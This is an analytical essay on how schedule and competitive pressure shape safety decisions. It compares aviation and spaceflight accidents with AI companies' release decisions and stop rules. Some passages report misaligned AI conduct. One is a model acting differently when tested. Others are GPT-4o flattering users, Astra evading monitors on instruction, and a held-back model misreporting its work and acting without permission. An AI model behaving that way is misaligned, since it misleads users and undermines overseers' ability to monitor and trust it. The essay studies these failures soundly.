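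Someone deciding whether to halt an AI training run may be able to trust their judgement if the problem is a familiar hardware fault, because engineers have seen many of those and soon learn whether a repair worked. The decision is harder if the model has started to behave differently when it is being tested. Nobody knows how reliably this precedes harm, and the connection may change with each generation of models. Even a senior engineer may have seen only a handful of cases. Engineers who halt the run never find out what would have happened, and a run that continues without visible trouble proves little when the suspected problem is concealment. Judgement in this second case therefore fails both conditions, however distinguished the person who makes it.

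A formula wouldn't solve this, because it needs many similar cases and a measurable outcome. The company has to rely on explicit argument instead, ideally with a stop rule (a condition for halting) that it wrote before the run began. Still, Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of real expertise to notice that a situation fits no familiar pattern. An experienced engineer who says "I've never seen this before" is giving useful evidence, even if the engineer's guess about the cause isn't reliable enough to use.

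### Pilots who press on

Flight crews often continue with a plan after conditions have changed, which researchers call plan continuation bias. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, examined 37 airline accidents to which crews had contributed. Poor tactical decisions played a part in 25 of them, and crews commonly carried on, for instance with a landing, when the signs favoured doing something else. Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation in 2006, described a NASA study of 19 more recent accidents, at least nine of which showed the same bias.

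In one of them, a Southwest Airlines jet approached Burbank, California, in March 2000 far too high and fast. At 1,000 feet it was descending at more than three times the proper rate, and automatic "pull up" warnings were sounding. The first officer realised that the approach was outside the limits, but he didn't speak up because the captain was already trying to correct it. The jet touched down more than 40 knots too fast, crashed through a fence and stopped near a service station across the street. Two passengers were seriously hurt. The captain said afterwards that he hadn't known how fast the jet was going.

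Berman and Dismukes think that almost any experienced crew could have done the same. No instrument showed whether the aircraft would stop before the end of the runway, so the pilots had to judge this from speed, height and several other factors while already overloaded. Going around, which means breaking off a landing and circling to try again, always takes extra time and fuel, whereas continuing the landing is very unlikely to end in an accident. Each time a crew lands safely after a bad approach, the next one seems less risky.

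One study suggests that crews who press on have often misread the situation rather than knowingly accepted the danger. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015) identified 212 crew errors in 12 accidents and classed only 16 as poor decisions or choices of action. The largest group, 50, were failures to understand the situation. This is compatible with Orasanu and Martin's 25 accidents out of 37, because an accident in the later study involved about 18 errors on average and one bad decision may be enough. The 2015 study could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload or time pressure.

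All these studies started from accidents, and Orasanu and Martin admit that they couldn't tell whether crews make the same errors on flights that end well. *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) provides some of that comparison. Rhoda and Pawlak matched radar and flight tracks around Dallas–Fort Worth on nine stormy days and found nearly 2,000 encounters between arriving aircraft and storms. Pilots flew through the storm in two-thirds of these encounters, and in nearly all the encounters within 20 to 30 kilometres of the airport.

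Pilots were more likely to fly through storms near the airport if they were more than 15 minutes late, following another aircraft, or flying after dark. The link with lateness looks like schedule pressure, but storms also cause delays, so late aircraft may have arrived in different weather. Following another aircraft might be sensible if the one in front has just come through safely, or it might be imitation. Flying into these storms was normal practice, so the crews who crashed in such weather had probably not been unusually reckless.

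### A rule that almost nobody follows

Airlines require pilots to abandon the landing and go around if an approach is unstable, for instance too fast or too high. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots go around from only about 3% of those, according to *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017). At these rates, a pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would have about twelve unstable ones a year and go around from an unstable approach about once every three years.

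To find out why, Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, asked more than 2,300 pilots to recall what they had thought and felt before their last such decision. Blajev and Curtis (2017), summarising the whole project in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and that managers paid little attention to whether anyone followed them. The survey can't show whether pilots ignore the rule because they find it unrealistic, or call it unrealistic because they have ignored it many times without harm.

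Unstable approaches contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020, according to *Examining Unstable Approaches* by IATA, the airlines' trade association. If 4% of approaches are unstable, an unstable approach is about eight times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident. This figure is rough because investigators judge what contributed to an accident after they know that it happened.

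But going around is also risky. Crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Out of a million approaches, 40,000 would be unstable. At current rates, pilots would go around from 1,200 of those, with 120 potentially hazardous results. If they obeyed the rule and went around from all 40,000, there would be 4,000 such results. Blajev and Curtis therefore want to change the criteria as well as enforce them, because the current ones may demand go-arounds when the danger is very low. An AI company could make the same mistake with a stop rule. If the rule halts work too often for trivial reasons, staff will learn to override it.

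### Who may stop the work

The first officer at Burbank knew enough to stop the landing but kept quiet. The Berkeley researchers, who studied American aircraft carriers at sea in the 1980s, found a different custom on the flight decks. Even the lowest-ranking sailor who saw a danger had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations without asking a superior first. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and often praised one who was right.

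The researchers chose carriers because they already had a reputation for reliability, so the fieldwork can't show that this custom produced the safety record. The custom may also be easier to keep up on a carrier than in a company. A false alarm on deck delays some aircraft for minutes, and the crew soon learn that it was false. An engineer who halts a product launch may delay it by weeks, and nobody may ever know whether the decision was right.

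### What engineers say about deadlines

Software teams usually work to deadlines of weeks or months rather than minutes. In 2020, Miikka Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on time pressure in software engineering and found that most of the better studies reported higher productivity and lower quality. Managers see the extra output at once, but many defects appear only later, so a company can easily conclude that tight deadlines work.

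Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring AI ethics into products at technology companies. The interviewees described struggling to get attention for ethics when their companies were focused on the next launch, and said that people who raised problems took a personal risk. Interviews like these are good evidence that such conflicts occur and of how they unfold, but not of how common they are, partly because frustrated people may be more willing to talk.

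Surveys can reach far more people. In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who certified its aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived possible undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these answers about two years before the first of the two 737 MAX crashes. The answers were a reason to investigate, but they don't show that pressure changed any approval, since an engineer can feel pressured and still refuse to sign.

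The opposite error is harder to detect. Members of a team that has gradually come to accept lower standards, as Vaughan described, may honestly report that nobody is pressing them to do anything wrong. A drop in reported pressure could therefore mean that conditions have improved or that people have got used to them.

People who don't answer a survey can also matter more than those who do. Suppose 40% of a company's staff respond and 39% of them report undue pressure. The true share of staff who felt it could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the others did, to 76%, if all of them did but were afraid to say so. To learn whether pressure affects safety-critical choices, the company would have to compare the answers with its records, for example by checking whether the teams that reported the most pressure had waived the most tests.

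## What accident investigations found

People usually have to answer an accident investigator's questions, whereas they can ignore a company survey. Investigators can also demand memos and telephone records. The cases below differ most in how much time people had to decide.

| Case | What people had to decide | Time they had | Who could have chosen differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Whether to launch in unusual cold | 19 hours | The booster's maker and its NASA managers |
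| Columbia, 2003 | Whether to get pictures of a possibly damaged wing | About two weeks | The managers running the flight |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Whether an odd pressure reading meant a leaking well | About three hours | BP's supervisors and the rig crew |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Whether to ground the aircraft after a first crash | Four months | The regulator, Boeing or any airline |
| Titan, 2022–23 | Whether to keep diving after a loud bang in the hull | Eleven months | The company's chief executive |
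| Cruise, 2023 | What to tell officials about an injured pedestrian | About twelve hours | Senior management |
| Starliner, 2024 | Whether to bring astronauts home in a faulty capsule | Eleven weeks | NASA's leaders |

The people in the Challenger, Deepwater Horizon and Cruise cases had less than a day to decide. Those in the other cases had weeks or months, so lack of time explains little of what they did.

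### The night before Challenger

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. On some flights, gas had eroded a ring or leaked past it (engineers called such a leak "blow-by"). On January 27, 1986, NASA postponed the launch of Challenger until 9:38 the next morning because of high winds, and forecasters expected an overnight temperature of about 22°F (−6°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

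The engineers first raised this with NASA by telephone at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, understood them to be asking for a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call and thought they were only raising questions. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided not to.

A second, larger call began at 8:45. Thiokol's head of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when asked. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that such a rule might delay the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would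 not launch against Thiokol's advice.

At that point the launch was effectively off. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson used a sketch and photographs to make their case again, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager present, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason later testified that the discussion had brought out a point in favour of launching, which was that rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed in tests. This didn't address the engineers' worry about stiff rings. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision, and at about 11 pm the company recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke.

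Lund said he changed his mind because what he had to prove had changed. NASA had always made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready, but that night he found himself trying to show that they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay and told the NASA managers that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Yet Hardy had taken one of McDonald's remarks on the call as support for launching. At around 11:30 Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but didn't mention the O-rings, because he considered that matter settled at his level. Aldrich testified that he had never heard of Thiokol's objections, and so did the launch director and the NASA executive above them. It was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the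 Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

### What all the flights would have shown

NASA's best argument on the call was that blow-by had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F, so cold didn't seem to be the cause. The Commission found that the managers had compared temperatures only among the seven flights with damaged rings. Four of these launched at 63°F or below and three at 66°F or above, and they show no pattern. The link between cold and damage appears only when the flights without damage are included.

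| Temperature of the rings | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The four coldest of the 24 flights all had damage, compared with three of the other 20 (15%). If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven damaged flights would be (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about one in 300.

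The engineers may not have been able to draw up this table in an afternoon, since they didn't have the launch temperature of every flight. The table also leaves out the evidence that impressed Boisjoly most. He had inspected the used boosters and found jet-black soot along a 110-degree arc of one joint after the 53°F launch, but less soot, and not as black, after the 75°F launch. No table of past flights could show what would happen at a temperature more than 20°F below the coldest of them. Mulloy had two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but in a test rig rather than a real joint.

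Statisticians later used the full record to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F as at least 13%, compared with about 2% at 60°F. If the true figure was 13%, Challenger would have survived about seven out of eight such launches. After any of those seven, it would have looked as if Boisjoly had nearly stopped a good launch for no reason.

### Three explanations of the same record

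The Rogers Commission blamed the way people had passed on information and made the decision. It found that managers at Marshall tended to keep problems to themselves and had waived a formal launch constraint on the boosters for six flights in a row. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work, thought the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by people who knew the joints were faulty and failed to fix them, rather than poor communication.

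Diane Vaughan argues that the people involved in the Challenger launch decision were following the rules. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct but gave up that idea in the thirteenth month of her research. The waivers that had shocked the Commission were signed documents that NASA's procedures required after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which one commissioner likened to Russian roulette, appeared in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle too. The engineers who opposed the launch had helped to write the earlier analyses that found the damage acceptable, an example of what she calls the normalisation of deviance.

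Vaughan also found that the Commission had worked from a skewed sample. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call, but only the seven who opposed the launch testified at the hearings. Boisjoly told the Commission that nobody in the room had spoken in favour of launching, but he was referring to the room in Utah, and people can stay silent out of agreement as well as fear. Vaughan had about ten years for her research, whereas President Reagan had given the commissioners three months, so they split up the work and searched the documents by keyword.

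The explanations suggest different remedies. If the Commission was right, NASA needed to get warnings to the top. Vaughan's account gives less reason to expect this to work, because day-long arguments among engineers had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the highest review. An episode from December 1985 fits her view particularly well. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, asked for the O-ring problem to be marked as closed, though he was on the team still trying to fix it. When the chairman asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system then listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error, so it didn't come up as an open constraint in the reviews before the launch.

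Reinartz's choice not to tell Aldrich fits the Commission's account better, because he made it that evening, after Lovingood had advised the opposite. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F limit. He may well have been right, but he testified after seven people had died, and hindsight may have influenced his answer.

### From Columbia to the Titan

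Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle. On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers, like Lund, had to prove there was danger, which they couldn't do without the pictures.

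NASA had also promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and sent managers a screensaver that counted down the days. Treating foam as a serious danger would have delayed later flights. The schedule's influence on the refusals is hard to judge, because managers also believed nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit. The board later found that a rescue by another shuttle might have been possible, though risky, if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

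The crew of the oil rig Deepwater Horizon had much less time. On April 20, 2010, they were closing up a well for BP, about six weeks behind schedule, at a cost of roughly $1 million a day. To check that the cement was holding, they lowered the pressure in the well and watched to see whether it rose again. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign of a leak. A smaller pipe showed no flow, although the two should have agreed. Crew members offered a harmless explanation for the high reading, and BP's supervisors accepted the test because the smaller pipe showed no flow. One rig supervisor, Wyman Wheeler, thought something was wrong, but his shift ended. The well blew out less than two hours after the test, and eleven people died.

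The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill listed nine decisions that increased the risk, most of which saved time, but its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said he had found no case of anyone consciously putting money before safety. The commission had no comparable list for wells that didn't blow out, and crews may have saved time in the same ways on many of those. Its finding about the pressure test is more useful. Neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for interpreting the test, so the crew had to decide what counted as a failure while looking at a result they didn't want.

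After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon suspected a new flight-control program. A single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that an unrepaired fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to a 2020 report by investigators for the House transportation committee. The second crash, in Ethiopia, came 132 days after the first and killed 157 people. At the estimated average rate of roughly one crash every three years, the chance of a crash in that time was about 11%, or somewhat less because the fleet was still small. The officials had an estimate of the danger, which Thiokol's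 engineers lacked, and still chose to let the aircraft fly until the repair was ready.

The Titan submersible took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. At the end of a dive in July 2022, people heard a loud bang, and the sensors on its carbon-fibre hull gave different readings afterwards. OceanGate, the company that ran it, didn't investigate properly, stored the vessel outdoors through a Canadian winter and resumed diving in 2023. In June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. US Coast Guard investigators, who reported in August 2025, found that the company had used the threat of dismissal to keep staff from raising safety concerns. It had fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, in 2018 after he objected to the lack of testing. By 2022 Rush was the only person who could easily have stopped the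 dives, and he wanted them to continue more than anyone else did.

### Twelve hours at Cruise

In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise had to decide what to tell the authorities about a crash involving one of its driverless cars. At about 9:30 pm on October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also struck her. Cruise later explained that the car mistook this for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. On the morning of October 3, Cruise staff had to brief the mayor's office and state and federal regulators.

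Cruise and its owner, General Motors, later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong in those briefings. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). They found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Managers had decided to rely on the video of the accident rather than describe it. Poor internet connections made it hard for some officials to see the whole video, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had dragged the woman. Meanwhile, the company's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for a collision that a human driver had caused.

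The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and rejected the idea that showing a video could replace a full account. But they found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Tired people who felt unfairly accused may well have thought mainly about the part of the story that cleared them. Time pressure is a less likely explanation, because telling the officials about the dragging would have taken ten seconds, and Cruise had three weeks to correct the impression before California suspended its driverless permit on October 24.

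Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own, so readers can't tell whether any of the pressure came from Cruise's owner. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000. The admission doesn't prove that the staff who gave the first briefings meant to deceive anyone, but it suggests that the law firm's finding may have been too lenient.

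### When the doubters won at NASA

The 2024 Starliner flight repeated one feature of the Challenger call. While the two astronauts waited on the space station, some people discussing their return felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes this and other findings from an investigation based on 66 interviews. Some interviewees thought strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme were lobbying for the capsule, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Others recalled yelling in meetings.

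Yet the doubters prevailed, and NASA brought the capsule back empty. On the way down a thruster in the crew module failed. If the one remaining backup had failed too, anyone aboard would have died.

Having to prove that something is unsafe therefore doesn't always lead to a bad decision. The people who doubted Starliner had eleven weeks, ground tests of the thrusters and another spacecraft that could bring the crew home, while Boisjoly had one evening and some photographs. A single comparison can't show which of these differences mattered, but all of them made it easier to say no.

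The investigators also criticised NASA for not classifying the flight as a mishap while it was under way. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) attributes this partly to concern for the programme's reputation. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut and member of NASA's safety panel, argued that declaring a mishap early would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return.

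### Good decisions under the same pressure

Investigators praised the most hurried Starliner decision, which was to go ahead with the docking. Thruster failures on the way to the station had left the capsule unable to move forward, and the team docked after recovering four of the five failed thrusters. The investigators thought that backing away for another attempt, or returning straight to Earth, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew in greater danger. That reasoning would have been sound even if the docking had failed, so the praise doesn't rest only on the outcome.

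The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov made the best-known good decision under pressure while on duty at an early-warning centre on the night of September 26, 1983. His computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

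Petrov probably kept one error out of a decision process that contained several checks, at a time when Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an attack. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war single-handedly is doubtful. He couldn't launch anything himself, and Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that no one would have decided on a nuclear strike from the data of a single warning system. The mission had an interest in making the old system look safe, but other officers would at least have had a chance to check the alarm. The story became public only in the 1990s, and much of the detail comes from Petrov's own interviews, in which he put the odds that he was right at about even.

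### What investigators don't count

The managers on the Challenger call compared only the flights with damage. Accident investigators similarly compare failures with other failures. Suppose managers feel schedule pressure in 900 of 1,000 launch decisions, and 1% of launches end in an accident whether there is pressure or not. Investigators would find pressure before nine of the ten accidents, although it hadn't caused any of them.

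The shuttle programme was under constant pressure to fly, but people often resisted it. Vaughan notes that NASA delayed Challenger's last launch three times and the flight before it seven times. The same engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. Starliner's managers were within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before its crewed flight. They were therefore under pressure for most of that period, but they also postponed the launch often.

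Many people also know an investigation only from its summary. The first volume of the Rogers Commission's report misled Vaughan for months, until she read the testimony and documents behind it. Dan Luu read five news stories about the Cruise report, then skimmed the report itself, and suspected that four of the stories were written by people who hadn't read it.

To measure how pressure affects decisions, researchers would need to start from the warnings instead of the accidents. They could list every occasion on which a contractor's engineers advised NASA to wait, note how close the deadline was, and count how often managers agreed, much as Rhoda and Pawlak did for pilots and thunderstorms. For launches, the hardest warnings to find would be those that engineers withdrew before anyone wrote them down. Thiokol's might have been one of these if its managers had held their private discussion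 before the call.

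## Release decisions at AI companies under competition

Most of what outsiders know about release decisions at AI companies comes from company documents, people who speak under their own names, and staff who talk to reporters anonymously. A company's documents are good evidence of what it promised and of anything it admits against its own interest. Anonymous staff can describe what the company would rather leave out, but readers can't tell how many colleagues disagree with them.

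### From six months to a few days

In 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people involved in the testing, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, then the company's newest model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI had shortened testing to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and had run some specialised tests, such as whether a model could help with biological weapons, only on older and weaker models. One tester called the haste "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

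OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR, an outside tester, partly confirmed the complaint on the record. It said that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have revealed more of the model's abilities (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). Earlier that year, METR had received an unfinished version of another model, GPT-4.5, a week before its release. These statements show that one outside group had little time, but not how long OpenAI's own staff had or whether competition was the reason.

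Automation may or may not make up for the lost time. Suppose testers have a 2% chance each day of finding a dangerous ability. They would have a 97% chance of finding it in 180 days but only a 13% chance in seven, so automated tools would have to work about 26 times as fast to close the gap. That is believable if somebody has already written a test for the ability, but much less so if no test covers it.

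### An update that felt slightly off

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

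OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite a hunch that something was wrong. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision, and it was a poor one even without hindsight. The favourable user trial was weak evidence because a trial that measures whether people like a model can't show that the model is too eager to please. OpenAI could have worked that out before the release. The testers' unease is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble. If they objected every time, their objections carried little information.

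OpenAI's account doesn't mention competitors, so the episode is better evidence of trusting numbers over unease than of racing competitors. Boisjoly had the same difficulty on the Challenger call, when he couldn't put a figure on what he had seen. OpenAI could reverse its decision within days because the model ran on the company's own computers, whereas a developer that releases a model for download can't withdraw the copies people already have.

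OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. In November 2026, the outside testers METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce began assessments on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes this work as a pilot. A team working inside the company should learn more than one with a week's access to an unfinished model, but it is too early to know whether the pilot's findings can delay a launch.

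### How a threshold is meant to bind

People who write a stop rule in advance don't yet know which product it will delay, which is a great advantage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such rules for three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

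OpenAI staff run automated tests, having set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides what the results mean. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level.

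The advisory group, however, weighs the scores with all the other evidence to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and top management can reject its recommendation. Pilots ignore most of their go-around rules even though they can read their speed and height off instruments. A company that wants to continue has more room to persuade itself that it is allowed to, because no instrument shows whether a model has crossed a threshold.

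Under the framework, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The last condition stops two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but it would let every company weaken its safeguards until they were only just stronger than those of the least careful one. The condition about overall risk becomes easier to satisfy as the existing risk rises. If a rival's careless release had already created a 10% chance of catastrophe, a company whose weaker safeguards added one percentage point could call that a small change, although the same point would double a risk of 1%. If five companies in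 turn each increased the existing risk by a tenth, it would rise from 10% to 16%, and each could say that its own part was minor.

### The first model at Critical

The rule for Critical models was first tested in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. In the meantime, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the protections, and it now considered them sufficient. It released Astra on September 3.

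The stop rule seems to have partly worked, since OpenAI was in a close race and still delayed a product it badly wanted to sell. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the rule, because OpenAI was also reacting to the Hugging Face incident. In 2025 the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its September 2026 announcement does not mention an update. OpenAI relied on its own safeguards and did not invoke the clause about rivals.

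Those safeguards were better than before but far from perfect. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model, and there were further protections in case it failed to refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was also harder to monitor, and that it sometimes succeeded when researchers told it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI decided how good the safeguards had to be, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders can't tell whether a company with no rivals would have waited longer.

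### The promise Anthropic took back

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, dropped that implied promise but kept the protections already in place.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The ambiguity arose, for example, in tests of biological knowledge. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials ended after stronger models were already available. The policy adds that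 if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In this case, the evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment is about as strong as such evidence can be, because the company gives competition as a reason in its own policy. It is not evidence that any particular model was released with weaker protection.

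In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments by making the change, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at the company, answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It also admits that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself not to change course later.

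The old promise did have an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it at first covered only an extreme emergency, and that the second version widened it to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause. They disliked the revision at first but came to think that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would evade.

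That is a fair point about honesty, but the revision also makes it easier to release a dangerous model. A company that wanted to do so would previously have had to break or reinterpret a public promise, whereas now it has to publish a report on the risk. Williams and Freund concede that a report which admits an unacceptable risk and still defends the release will cause less outcry than breaking the promise would have.

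Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay in some situations, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams.

| Situation | Does Anthropic commit to delay? |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Rivals are close, and all of them can argue strongly that their models are safe | Yes, until it matches their protections |
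| Rivals are close, and at least one of them can't | No |

Most people would call the third situation a race, and *Racing to the Precipice* finds the most danger there. Anthropic would say that a delay in this situation achieves nothing because the careless rival carries on. But any developer can say this as long as one careless rival exists, and a developer can usually find one.

By May 26, 2026, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy. The board must approve each change, and the company publishes the changes. But Anthropic can still rewrite the policy every month, so the policy constrains the company mainly by making changes embarrassing.

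### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned; it had been aiming for October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

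This is much firmer evidence than an anonymous complaint because a named official gave specific reasons. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat faults of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch. A rule based only on a model's capabilities would not have covered them, because they concern how the model tends to behave.

Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but did not want to rely on the company's word alone. Fazl Barez of Oxford asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's noted that the information OpenAI provided didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

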